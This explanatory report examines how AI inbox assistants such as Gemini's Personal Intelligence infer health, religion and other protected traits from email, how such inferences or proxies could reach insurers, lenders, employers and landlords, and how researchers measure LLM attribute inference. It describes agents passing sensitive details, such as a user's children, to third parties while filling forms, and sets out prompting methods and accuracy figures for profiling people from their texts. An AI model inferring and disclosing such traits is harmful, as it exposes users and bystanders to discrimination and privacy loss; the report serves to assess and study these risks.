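# AI assistants that read email, the traits they can infer, and discrimination by proxy

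## What an inbox assistant can see, and what a proxy is

An inbox assistant is an AI system that a person gives access to their email, and often their calendar and contacts, so that it can answer questions or act for them. For example, it can find the date of a car's next inspection in an old reminder from the garage. It can also infer things that no message states, such as an illness from a monthly pharmacy receipt or money trouble from a run of payment reminders. If an insurer, lender, employer or landlord acts on such an inference, or on data that stands in for it, a person may pay more for cover or lose a flat because of a trait that the decision-maker is legally required to ignore.

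Google's version, Personal Intelligence, shows how fast this kind of access has spread. It connects Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the chat app of the same name, to a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google began testing it with paying subscribers in the US on 14 January 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*) and opened it to free users there in March (Google, 2026, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*). In April, Android Authority reported that Google had extended the Gemini app's version to subscribers around the world, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In May, Google was rolling out the version inside AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, to nearly 200 countries and territories with no subscription required (Google, 2026, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*). On 23 November,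 Google invited AI Mode users to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app too (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*). Wallet came first, with the other two expected a few weeks later (Schenck, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*).

Gmail has more than 3 billion users, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), though presumably far fewer have connected their mailbox to an AI assistant. Microsoft's Copilot works with Outlook mail and calendars, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can both search a Gmail account that the user connects. These products work in broadly the same way, but their terms on storage and training may differ, so an assessor has to read each provider's terms.

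### From permission to action

The app connections are off by default, and Woodward stresses that the user decides which apps to link. In AI Mode, the setting is under the user's profile, in the search personalization settings, as Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users* describes. In the Gemini app, however, "Google Workspace" is a single connection, and Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists the apps it includes: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet. A person who wants help finding a flight confirmation therefore also gives Gemini access to years of documents and work chats.

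When a user asks something, the system has to search for the right messages because it cannot read them all. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. For Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, the window held a million tokens (word fragments), and Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that one user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which the model runs searches over the person's data and the system selects and condenses what looks relevant until it fits. Part of the search is dense retrieval, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then rank messages by how similar their lists are to the question's list. A search about an operation can bring up a letter from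 a surgical ward even if the letter never uses the word "operation".

This matters when judging the risk. Much of what the model infers about a person depends on what somebody asks, because the question determines which messages it reads. An assistant that has only handled travel plans may have inferred nothing about its user's health, but the material for such an inference is still in the mailbox, and another question could lead the assistant to read it.

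The third step is reading and combining. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who wants restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model looks up the booking and the flight times, then infers the user's tastes from past restaurant reservations without being told them. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* identifies this inference as the difference from earlier features, which relied on users to supply the facts themselves. The same method would also infer a diagnosis from old appointments. Google warns on its help page that the data may touch on race, religion and health, and that Gemini uses it to form insights about the user and about "people in your world".

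Google's guardrail is that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, Woodward writes, but will discuss the subject if the user raises it. This limits what the assistant brings up unprompted, but the assistant can still read the clinic's letter. The guardrail is also worded as an aim, so an assessor should want to see how often the model meets it.

The assistant also retains some of what it learns. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in October 2026, describes a memory summary of what Gemini has gathered about the user, which the user can bring up by typing "What do you know about me?" and then correct or delete. Gemini also draws on past chats in later answers. It can therefore retain a fact from an email after the user disconnects the email account. In its setup instructions of March 2026, Google tells users who want Gemini to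 forget something to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app it came from. If the user does only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again in the mailbox or in an old chat. Deleting the original email may have no effect on the assistant for some days.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but it keeps those that human reviewers have looked at for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the rest. Google does not train its models directly on the inbox, but it does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces while answering, after taking steps to reduce personal information. It acknowledges that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself. Until recently, turning off chat history also turned off this training and the Workspace connection. Google began to separate chat history from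 consent to training in November 2026, according to iMagazine's *Google zmienia zasady prywatności w Gemini* (2026). However, Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that connecting Gmail to certain Google services can now let the contents of emails influence the ads a person sees.

The last step is acting, which the assistant may do without waiting for a question. Daily Brief, which Google introduced in May, goes through a subscriber's inbox, calendar and tasks overnight and prepares a morning digest. Gmail Live answers spoken questions by searching several email threads at once. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) describes its October release to US work accounts. Google also sells employers a separate product, Gemini Enterprise, which scans recent emails, calendars and documents to brief staff on their colleagues and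 projects, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*.

The agent that Google launched as Gemini Spark, and now calls Tasks in Gemini, goes furthest. It can operate a web browser and enter the information a website asks for. It passes on whatever information it needs to finish a task. Google tells users that this can include details they find sensitive, and that Gemini may share data with third parties "unexpectedly". *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Google has kept Spark out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK and has given no reason.

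### Why a mailbox gives so much away

Hardly anyone chooses what is in their mailbox the way they choose what to put on a social media profile. Pharmacies, clinics, banks, schools, congregations and courts write most of the mail, each for its own purposes, and it piles up for years because deleting it takes effort and storage is cheap. Each sender sees only a small part of the person's life, but the mailbox brings their messages together. Because the messages are dated, they also show changes, such as gym receipts stopping in March and physiotherapy bookings starting in April.

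An inbox also holds other people's private information. When a user asks for a summary of a friend's email, Gemini processes the friend's personal data. Where EU or UK data protection law applies, Google justifies this by "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not depend on the friend's consent. A relative's genetic test result is personal data about the relative, but it is also evidence about the user. For example, well under one per cent of people carry a harmful variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. That share is the base rate, the starting estimate before any evidence about a particular person. Each child of a carrier, however, has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant. If a mother emails her son that she carries one, the estimate for him rises from well under one per cent to fifty per cent, even if he has never taken a test.

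A mailbox reveals a lot, but the conclusions drawn from it can be wrong. Venkatachary lists mistakes that Google already knows about, and several of them matter a good deal when the subject is health instead of shopping. The model may take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as a sign of the user's own taste when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may mistake a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend. It tends to treat a confirmation as proof that a purchase or booking went ahead, so it misses returns and cancellations, and it can go on recommending anniversary dinners after a divorce. The same errors with a prescription collected for a neighbour, or an appointment the user never kept, could produce a false medical history, which can harm the user as much as a true one.

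### Traits, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, disability or genetic status, that a given law bars a given decision-maker from using. A US employer may not reject an applicant for being 55, but life insurers routinely price by age. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 applies to health insurers and most employers but not to life insurers, although Florida has restricted life insurers under its own law since 2020. Whether an inference is legally dangerous therefore depends on the trait inferred and on who would use it, where, and for what.

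A sensitive inference is a conclusion, true or false, about a private or protected trait, drawn from data that does not state that trait. An assistant makes one when it concludes from receipts for test strips that someone is probably diabetic, but not when it copies that statement from a doctor's letter.

The receipts in that example are cues, pieces of data from which someone can infer a trait. A proxy is a piece of data that stands in for the trait when somebody makes a decision. The same receipt is a cue if a model infers from it that the buyer has diabetes, and a proxy if a pricing formula charges buyers of test strips more without any reference to diabetes. The second case is harder to spot because there is no written conclusion for an auditor to find.

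Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A landlord who turns down Muslim applicants does this, and so does one who guesses applicants' religion from their names and turns down those who seem Muslim. Whether a particular statute also covers treatment based on a guess depends on its wording.

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms members of a protected group more than others. In the classic American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for jobs that needed neither, which shut out Black workers at a higher rate. A claim does not require intent, but the decision-maker can usually defend the rule by showing that the business needs it, and some laws do not recognise such claims. Proxy discrimination is a narrower kind of disparate impact in which the neutral factor is useful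 to the decision-maker at least partly because it stands in for the protected trait.

### Dana's application

An invented case helps distinguish these. Dana applies for life insurance in a place that bars insurers from using genetic results. Dana's mailbox contains a reminder from a genetics clinic, some pharmacy receipts, and messages from a mailing list for families with a cancer-related gene variant, but no test result.

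Each of these has another possible explanation. The reminder shows that Dana had an appointment, but not that Dana went or what the clinic found. The medicine may be for someone else in the household, and people sometimes join mailing lists for a relative's sake. But a model that reads all three together could reasonably conclude that Dana may carry the variant, because each one makes that more likely.

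Suppose the insurer gets some of this information. Dana could end up with the same premium in three different ways. If the insurer demanded the test result and based her premium on it, it would clearly break the rule. If it received the conclusion "likely carrier" and raised her premium, it would be treating her differently because of a suspected genetic trait, though its lawyers might reply that it had never used a genetic *result*. Or it might buy data on pharmacy purchases, find that certain purchases predict early claims, and charge those buyers more without any employee thinking about genes.

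An assessor therefore has four questions to answer. The first is whether anything Dana's assistant infers, or the receipts and mailing-list data beneath it, can reach the insurer. The second is how accurate the inference is compared with what the insurer could have guessed from the base rate alone. The third is whether the insurer's decision depends on the inference, since an insurer may hold damaging data and never use it, or use it for reasons unrelated to genes. The fourth is what limits the assistant's design and the law binding this particular insurer place on the inference.

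## Tracing the routes from a mailbox to a decision-maker

Dana's receipts can affect her premium only if the insurer receives them or something derived from them. There is no public evidence that any insurer, lender or employer has based a decision on what an inbox assistant inferred from someone's email. This is only mildly reassuring, because applicants rarely see the data behind a quote. General Motors sold driving data that reached insurers for years before most of its customers found out. Some lenders have also used scores based partly on applicants' email accounts, though without an assistant like today's.

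An assessor has at least five routes to check. In the table, "documented" means that a company has described the practice in its own terms, or that reporters or regulators have established it.

| Route | What passes along | Who controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own advertising | Summaries, excerpts and inferences within the provider; at most an audience label outside it | The provider, and the user through settings | Google's terms allow it; use in a decision is only possible |
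| An outside app with mailbox access | Messages to the app; receipt data or statistics to its customers | The app's developer | Sale of receipt data documented; use to price individuals only possible |
| An applicant who connects a mailbox | Messages, or a score | The decision-maker or a scoring firm | Documented for some loan scores; only possible for insurance |
| A mailbox the employer owns | Messages, search results, usage statistics | The employer | Access documented; decisions on inferred traits only possible |
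| An assistant that fills in forms or writes | Form entries, attachments, messages | The user, the assistant's maker and whoever designed the form | Sharing documented; an effect on a decision only possible |

### Advertising and the change of 16 October 2026

Google used to scan free Gmail accounts to choose ads. It stopped in 2017, after lawsuits and years of criticism, and from then on promised not to personalise ads with people's email. Google still says it does not base personalised ads on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos, but since 16 October 2026 it has made an exception for people who let its ad-supported services use that content.

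*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds two further edits. Google added a sentence saying that Search may process some of the data a user lets it access in order to personalise content, including ads. Google also added "personalized content from Google services" to its list of what personalised ads are based on, which previously included only a person's interests and activity. Sood broke the story a week later.

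The exception covers people who have connected Gmail or Photos to Search, which adults with a personal Google account can do in the supported countries. Connecting Gmail gives all of Google's Search services access to the mailbox. Someone who connects it so that AI Mode can help plan a holiday also gives access to Maps, Shopping, News, Translate and Discover, the feed of suggested articles in the Google app.

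Google says it will not base ads "directly" on the inbox. But on its help page for Search, it says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". There is little difference between an inbox and excerpts from it, since the "summary" of a short email, such as an appointment reminder, may be the whole email.

An email could shape an ad immediately, through the answer to a search. In Google's example, a user asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search uses details from an email to suggest things to do nearby. Google says ads will reflect the question, the context of the answer and the user's interests. If the email determines the answer, it also influences the ad beside it, even though no advertising system has accessed the inbox.

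The other route is slower and runs through the user's saved history. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, written before the change, pointed out that answers from AI Mode are saved in Search Services History, which Google uses for ads. A Google spokesperson said then that the company was not using Gmail data to target ads. In March, Google had said that, for now, people who had turned on Personal Intelligence would not see ads in AI Mode. It has since begun testing ads there for those users, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole for using your Gmail* (2026). The permission and the test are both documented, but there is no public information on how much a given email changes the ads a person sees.

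A user who changes their mind about connecting Gmail to Search has to disconnect the two and also delete the data Google has already collected. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, went through the steps for disconnecting and found a warning that Google can go on using that data, including for ads. The data is stored in Search Services History, where it can remain even after the original email is gone.

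None of this sends Dana's email to an insurer. Google says that advertisers cannot see the inbox and that it does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. An insurer could still get an audience label. An advertiser chooses the kind of person a campaign should reach, and can use the link in the ad to identify which campaign a visitor came from. If an insurer runs a campaign for frequent travellers, and Dana clicks on the ad and asks for a quote, the insurer can attach "frequent traveller" to her application. Nobody has documented an insurer doing this with a label that came from Gmail.

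The ban on sensitive categories would stop a campaign aimed at people with cancer, but might not stop one that reaches them by proxy. For example, a week's booking at a hotel beside a cancer hospital looks like travel, so Google's filter might miss it, depending on how Google classifies it.

### Why the Gemini app is different

Google also tells users, "Your Gemini Apps chats are not being used to show you ads," and promises to tell them clearly if that changes. This statement and the new policy can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because Personal Intelligence is one name for two separate connections. A person can connect Gmail to the Gemini app, to Search, or to both, and each connection has its own switch, history and terms.

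If the user asks about the hotel booking in the Gemini app, the answer goes into the Gemini activity record, which Google says it does not use for ads. If the user asks AI Mode the same question, the answer goes into Search Services History, which Google may use for ads, even though the email and the underlying family of models are the same. Shah notes that people who disconnect Gmail from Search can still use it in the Gemini app without it feeding into ads. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, says anything shared with Gemini can be used for ad personalisation, but Google's statement about Gemini chats contradicts this.

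Users could easily miss the distinction. Google first says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that personal data in Photos is "never used for ads". Further down the page, it repeats the promise but makes an exception for people who connect Photos to a service that supports ads.

There are still two reasons for caution about the Gemini app. First, Gemini can pass information to other Google services to answer a request, and Google says its general privacy policy governs that information. The chat itself may not be used for advertising, but a search or map lookup that results from it may follow other rules. It is unclear whether this data influences ads. Second, Google's statement describes current practice, which could change. Google added an exception to its promise about Gmail after nine years.

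### Apps with access to the mailbox

People also give apps from companies other than the provider access to their mailbox, for instance to unsubscribe from newsletters or organise travel plans. The messages themselves then leave the provider, and the app's developer decides what to do with them, within the law and the provider's contract. Google's terms, for example, forbid outside developers to use Gmail data to judge creditworthiness.

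The best-known resale of such data involved Unroll.me, a free service for clearing out unwanted newsletters. Its parent company, Slice Intelligence, collected receipts from users' inboxes and sold market research based on them. In April 2017, the New York Times reported that Uber had bought Slice's data on receipts from Lyft, its rival. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused Unroll.me of telling hesitant users it would not touch their personal emails while it was passing their receipts to Slice. Unroll.me settled in 2019.

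The Slice case shows that a company can build a business on reading receipts in bulk, and that users may have no idea the business exists. It does not show that anyone paid more for insurance because of a receipt. Slice said that it sold anonymised data, and a ride company doesn't need names to work out its rival's market share. To sell a pharmacy customer's record to an insurer, a company like Slice would have to keep the names attached and find a buyer willing to take the legal risk.

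Assistants are adding connections to outside tools. Gemini users can make them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Google says that it does not monitor or secure the data in custom connections, and that the outside service handles the data it receives under its own policies. An assessor who reads only Google's terms will therefore miss the terms that cover what the outside service does with the data.

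### How driving data reached insurers

Data about General Motors (GM) drivers reached insurers, a step missing from the Unroll.me case. GM's OnStar Smart Driver feature, which the company presented as a way to improve one's driving, recorded hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeding and late-night trips. GM passed the data to LexisNexis and Verisk, which compile reports on consumers, and they supplied insurers.

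Kashmir Hill brought this to wide attention in the New York Times in March 2024. One driver in her story, Kenn Dahl, said he was careful and had never caused an accident, but the cost of his car insurance rose by 21 per cent in 2022. When he asked LexisNexis for his file, it ran to 258 pages and listed 640 trips, with start and end times, distances and any sharp braking or acceleration. An insurance agent told him that the LexisNexis report was a factor in the increase.

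GM stopped sharing data with the two companies within weeks of the story. In January 2025 the FTC accused GM and OnStar of using a misleading enrolment process and of collecting and selling precise location and driving data without adequate consent. The FTC finalised its order a year later. The order bars GM for five years from giving location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal name for companies like LexisNexis that compile such files. For twenty years, GM must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with some exceptions such as emergencies, and must let drivers obtain and delete that data.

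The comparison with email has limits. Hard braking is obviously connected with accidents, so an insurer has a straightforward reason to want the data. An insurer would learn less from a mailbox about how someone drives and far more about who they are. But even driving data can act as a proxy. Night trips may predict crashes because driving in the dark is dangerous, but they can also identify nurses, cleaners and others on night shifts, who may differ from other drivers in sex or ethnicity.

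The driver's data went from the car maker to a data company, and from there to the insurer. The insurer did not have to ask the driver for anything, and a driver who wanted to know why their premium had risen had to think of asking a company they had probably never heard of. The same arrangement could carry pharmacy receipts from an email app to an insurer. The FTC's order would not prevent that, because it binds only GM and OnStar.

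### Applicants who connect their own mailbox

A lender or insurer could also ask applicants directly for access to their mailboxes. Lenddo, a credit-scoring company that began lending in the Philippines in 2011, did something similar when it asked people with little or no credit history to connect their social media and email accounts. It later sold scores based partly on that data to other lenders, who might never see the messages behind them. This is the nearest documented case of email feeding into a lender's decision, but it does not establish that the score inferred, or stood in for, a protected trait.

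The evidence is much weaker for two financial apps that mention Google data in their disclosures. One of them, the Indonesian credit app SkorLife, asks for access to Gmail. SkorLife says in its *Limited Use Disclosure* that it reads only credit reports sent by a licensed credit bureau, to monitor the user's own credit data. A credit report states a person's debts outright, so reading one involves no sensitive inference. But Gmail's permission to read messages covers the whole mailbox, so users have to trust SkorLife to read only the bureau's emails.

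The other is the loan app of IDFC FIRST Bank, an Indian lender. The bank says the app will follow Google's rules on user data, including the stricter ones for certain kinds of access, but does not specify which data the app receives. Those rules cover Google Drive files as well as email, so the statement is not evidence that the bank reads anyone's mailbox.

The closest precedent among insurers is firstcarquote, an app that the British insurer Admiral was about to launch in November 2016. It would offer discounts to young or first-time drivers who let it analyse their Facebook posts and likes. The Guardian reported that Admiral was looking for signs of personality traits it linked to safe driving. Short, concrete sentences, lists, and arrangements to meet friends at a set time and place would count in an applicant's favour. Exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" instead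 of "maybe" might suggest overconfidence and count against them. The discounts could reach £350 a year, and Admiral said that nobody would pay more because of their posts.

Admiral, a large insurer, had built the model and considered it ready for customers when Facebook blocked the plan just before the launch. Facebook's terms for developers forbade using its data to decide whether someone was eligible for something, such as a loan. Admiral launched a reduced version of the app in which people could log in with Facebook but their posts did not affect the price.

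The plan also shows how a proxy can affect a price without anyone intending it. Admiral wanted to measure conscientiousness, which is not a protected trait. But how people write sentences also varies with their first language, their age, and conditions such as dyslexia or autism. Unless Admiral had tested for this, it could not have known to what extent its model favoured native speakers rather than careful drivers.

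Admiral's defence was that the scheme was voluntary and could only lower the price. This defence is weaker for later customers than for the first ones. If the safest-looking applicants all connect their accounts and collect the discount, those who refuse will be riskier on average, by the model's measure, and the insurer will have a reason to raise the standard price. Someone who keeps their mailbox private because it contains letters from an oncologist would then pay more for refusing. A product team relying on consent should ask what happens to people who refuse.

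### When the employer owns the mailbox

An employer has less need for any of this because it usually controls the work account. Google tells people with organisation-managed accounts that their administrator may be able to access and retain their email, and restrict their ability to delete it or change their privacy settings. Staff still use these accounts for private matters, such as telling their manager about a hospital appointment or getting email from their child's school.

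Before AI assistants, learning much from those messages took time, because somebody had to search for and read them. Now a manager with the right permissions could ask an assistant which team members seem likely to go on long leave, and the assistant might base its answer on a pregnancy that nobody has announced. There is no public record of an employer doing this.

In 2020 Microsoft released Productivity Score, which initially let managers see by name how many days in the past month each employee had sent email or used chat. Critics called it workplace surveillance, and Microsoft removed the names within weeks. The tool counted activity and did not interpret messages, but even a count can be a proxy for a trait. For example, an employee who has dialysis three times a week may well have fewer active days.

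Google's advertising exception does not apply to these accounts, because only people with personal accounts can connect Gmail to Search. An assessor looking at a work assistant should focus on who in the company may query other people's mail and whether anyone logs those queries.

### Assistants that fill in forms and write to decision-makers

In the most direct route, the assistant itself gives the information to the decision-maker. Google's agent passes on the information a task needs, but somebody has to decide what the task needs. Dana knows not to mention the genetics clinic to an insurer that has no right to ask about it, but an agent filling in a box labelled "anything else we should know?" may include the clinic as a helpful detail.

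Housing is an even plainer example. Fast Company Middle East reports that when David Pierce, a journalist at The Verge, tried Google's Spark agent, it worked out from his Gmail the exact ages of his two children, his wife's dietary preferences and the names of the whole family. US law bars most landlords from turning people away because they have children. If an agent with that knowledge mentioned the children in a friendly introduction to a landlord, the landlord would learn of a protected trait without asking. A message can also reveal a trait through hints.

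Users can choose how often the Gemini app asks for permission before it acts, from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". On some Pixel phones, Gemini confirms the details it will share before making a phone call. For tasks on the web, Google advises people to supervise the agent closely and interrupt it if necessary. Close supervision is a lot to expect of someone who is using an agent to avoid filling in a form. Once the form is submitted, the user cannot recall it through Google, because deleting the record in Gemini does not delete the recipient's copy.

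The decision-maker also influences what information it receives. An agent has more opportunity to overshare when a landlord uses a form with a large free-text box, or a chatbot that keeps asking follow-up questions, than when the form has five specific fields. Google describes this sharing as part of how the product works. There is no documented case of an insurer, lender, employer or landlord treating someone worse because of it.

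### A checklist for one product

An assessor can map a product on a single sheet, with the mailbox on the left, the possible decision-makers on the right, and an arrow for every transfer in between.

1. List each connection separately, with every service it opens. For Google, that means one entry for the Gemini app and another for Search.
2. Label each arrow with what travels along it: whole messages, excerpts, a summary, an inference, a score or an audience label. If the provider says "summary", find out whether that can include a complete short email.
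3. Read the terms of the service that receives the data as well as those of the mailbox provider. Note whether they permit advertising, resale, or use in decisions about individuals.
4. Find every copy that remains after the user disconnects the mailbox or deletes the email, and write down how to delete each one.
5. Name the people and companies outside the provider that can receive data, including administrators, app developers, data brokers and the recipients of forms. Record who can stop each transfer, and whether the user sees the content before it leaves.
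6. Set up a test account with invented emails, such as a reminder from a clinic that does not exist. Give the assistant ordinary tasks, including an application form on a site you control, and look for the clinic in the form, the saved history and the assistant's memory.
7. Mark each arrow as observed, permitted by the terms, or only technically possible, and date it. A map of Google's product from 1 October 2026 would have been wrong about advertising by the 16th.

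## Measuring what a model can infer from personal messages

An assessor can use a map of routes to see where an inference about Dana could go, but not whether it would be correct. Researchers study the accuracy of such inferences with attribute inference tests, in which a model guesses a person's traits from their texts or other data.

Such a test needs texts from a group of people, a list of traits, the model's guesses and the true values. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, set it out formally. For each person, the tester puts the text into a fixed prompt that asks the model for a value for every trait on the list. The tester then compares the guesses with the true values:

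accuracy = correct guesses ÷ all guesses scored

An attacker only has to write a prompt for an existing model, with no further training. Some testers also report "top-3" accuracy, which gives credit if the right answer is among the model's first three guesses.

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer. If 70 per cent of the people in a test are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 70 per cent of the time, so a model that scores 75 per cent gains only five percentage points from reading the texts. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, made this comparison with small models on Reddit comments. The models could often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country of origin, but the results varied with the trait and the forum. Better-known studies leave this comparison out of their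 headline figures, so readers have to look for the base rates.

### How weak cues add up

A model can use general knowledge to infer a trait that no message mentions. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

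*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into two steps. The model first extracts facts that the user has stated, then combines them with general knowledge about the world and people. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can make plausible guesses about their job, their relationship with their manager and their health, even though they described none of these.

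Several cues together can support an inference that a single cue rarely could. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a certain illness, and that a certain kind of receipt is five times as common among them as among everyone else. Before anyone reads a person's email, the odds that the person has the illness are 1 to 99. Finding the receipt multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 per cent. Two more cues of the same strength bring the odds to 125 to 99, or about 56 per cent.

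This multiplication only works if the cues are independent. An appointment reminder, a hospital parking receipt and a feedback survey may all come from a single visit. If the visit was for a neighbour, all three are misleading. Together they may provide little more evidence than one cue, which would leave the probability near 5 per cent. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, so it may count one visit more than once. Such repetition is common in mailboxes. Even a small purchase can produce an order confirmation, a dispatch notice and a request for a review.

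The evidence for a trait can also be concentrated in a small share of a person's messages. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links each guess to the posts behind it. On long Reddit histories, the median guess about age or sex cited only about 3 per cent of the person's posts. A model given only the cited posts got the trait right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent when given the same number of random posts by the same person. If mailboxes are similar, a few messages out of thousands may reveal a trait, and an inbox assistant's search is designed to find the few messages that bear on a question.

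### From Reddit profiles to newer models

Much of the later research builds on a test by Staab and colleagues. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2 per cent of the time. It was right about sex 97.8 per cent of the time, but about income only 62.5 per cent of the time.

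The researchers estimated that the models did this at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. At that speed, the 112 or so hours the researchers spent reading would shrink to about half an hour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more ambitious use in *Profiling for Pennies*, where their agent compiled a profile of a person from public web pages within ten minutes for under $3.

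The Reddit users did not report their traits to the researchers, who inferred them from the comments. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong. The researchers also kept only the labels they were quite certain of, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160 combinations of person and trait, so wrong guesses about the other three-quarters would not have lowered a model's score. They had picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they put about a quarter of their labels in the easiest of five grades, where the text often more or less stated the trait.

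The eight traits don't include health or religion. Staab and colleagues point out that collections privacy researchers often use, such as the Enron emails, generally don't include people's true traits. It would therefore be hard to use company email to check a model's guesses about health or religion.

Because real profiles are too sensitive to share, many later tests use invented ones. In SynthPAI, language models write comments as made-up people with known traits. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) reports that most human readers could hardly tell these comments from real ones. But *AccretionLink* (2026) acknowledges that machine-written text has regularities of its own, which limit how far the results apply to human writing.

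Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 70.6 per cent on SynthPAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.5 per cent. Khan and colleagues, using Staab's method, got 88.7 per cent for GPT-4o on SynthPAI. Most of the difference between the two GPT-4o scores probably comes from the marking and the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 combinations of person and trait, and they accepted an age range that contained the true age, or a correct but less precise location. A fair comparison of two assistants therefore requires the same questions and the same marking rules.

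Khan and colleagues also tested real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex next to their username, after removing comments that stated the trait directly. Staab's method with GPT-4o was right about 92 per cent of the time, excluding a few users whose histories were too long for the model. This is better evidence than the 2023 result because the true values came from the users, but it covers only two traits, neither of which is nearly as rare as most illnesses.

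Today's assistants run on models several generations newer than GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). The newer models may well score higher, though progress on this task has been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models usually infer traits better than smaller ones from the same family, but not always better than those from other families.

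Some traits may also leave little trace in people's wording. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and other models podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or type of accent. The best models did modestly better than chance on sex and accent, and about as well as chance on age. However, the age labels were unreliable because they came from software that guesses age from a voice. Traits should be easier to infer from a mailbox than from a podcast, because a mailbox contains bookings, bills and letters from institutions that know the person's age.

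### PRIVA-SEE: guesses from 465 phones

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested inferences drawn from people's private data and asked those people whether the inferences were correct. They recruited 465 US adults through Prolific, a research recruitment site, and paid them $15 each. Participants installed an app called PRIVA-SEE and gave it access to their calendar, contacts, location and photos. The app did not read email, but many inbox assistants can also access calendars and contacts.

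PRIVA-SEE sent the researchers' server up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private". Two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 and a version of Llama 3.2 that can read images, then looked for sensitive information about the person. Both models came out in 2024 and were well behind the best models of 2026. Finally, the system picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and participants rated each one.

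Participants called 48.8 per cent of the inferences accurate and 16.7 per cent somewhat accurate. They called 30.9 per cent somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest.

About 8.5 per cent of the inferences concerned medical conditions, 2.6 per cent mental health and 4.5 per cent religion. The system inferred that one participant had ADHD from a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug that treats it. It inferred a connection to rheumatoid arthritis from the name of a clinic in someone's contacts, and involvement with Unitarian Universalism from a series of calendar events.

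The system also correctly identified one participant as a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Its stated reason was that many members lived in the area. This inference relies on the neighbourhood's base rate, so it would be wrong for every neighbour who belongs to another church or to none.

Many of the inferences were about other people, including some who had not installed the app. For example, the system inferred a pregnancy from an ultrasound appointment in a calendar, which the participant said was their sister-in-law's. It also inferred from a contact at a paediatric genetics service that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

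The user "or someone close to them" was the subject of 23.9 per cent of the inferences. This wording makes an inference much easier to get right. Most people are close to somebody with a chronic illness, so a participant could fairly rate such an inference as accurate, but it would hardly help an insurer decide whom to charge more.

Self-rating has other weaknesses. People cannot confirm what they do not know, such as whether they carry a gene variant, and they may deny what embarrasses them. They also tend to accept vague statements as descriptions of themselves. One PRIVA-SEE inference described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income who probably had dependents, which would fit millions of Americans. A study could control for this by mixing in inferences from a stranger's phone. If participants also rated 30 per cent of those accurate, the 48.8 per cent figure would be much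 weaker evidence of what the model can infer.

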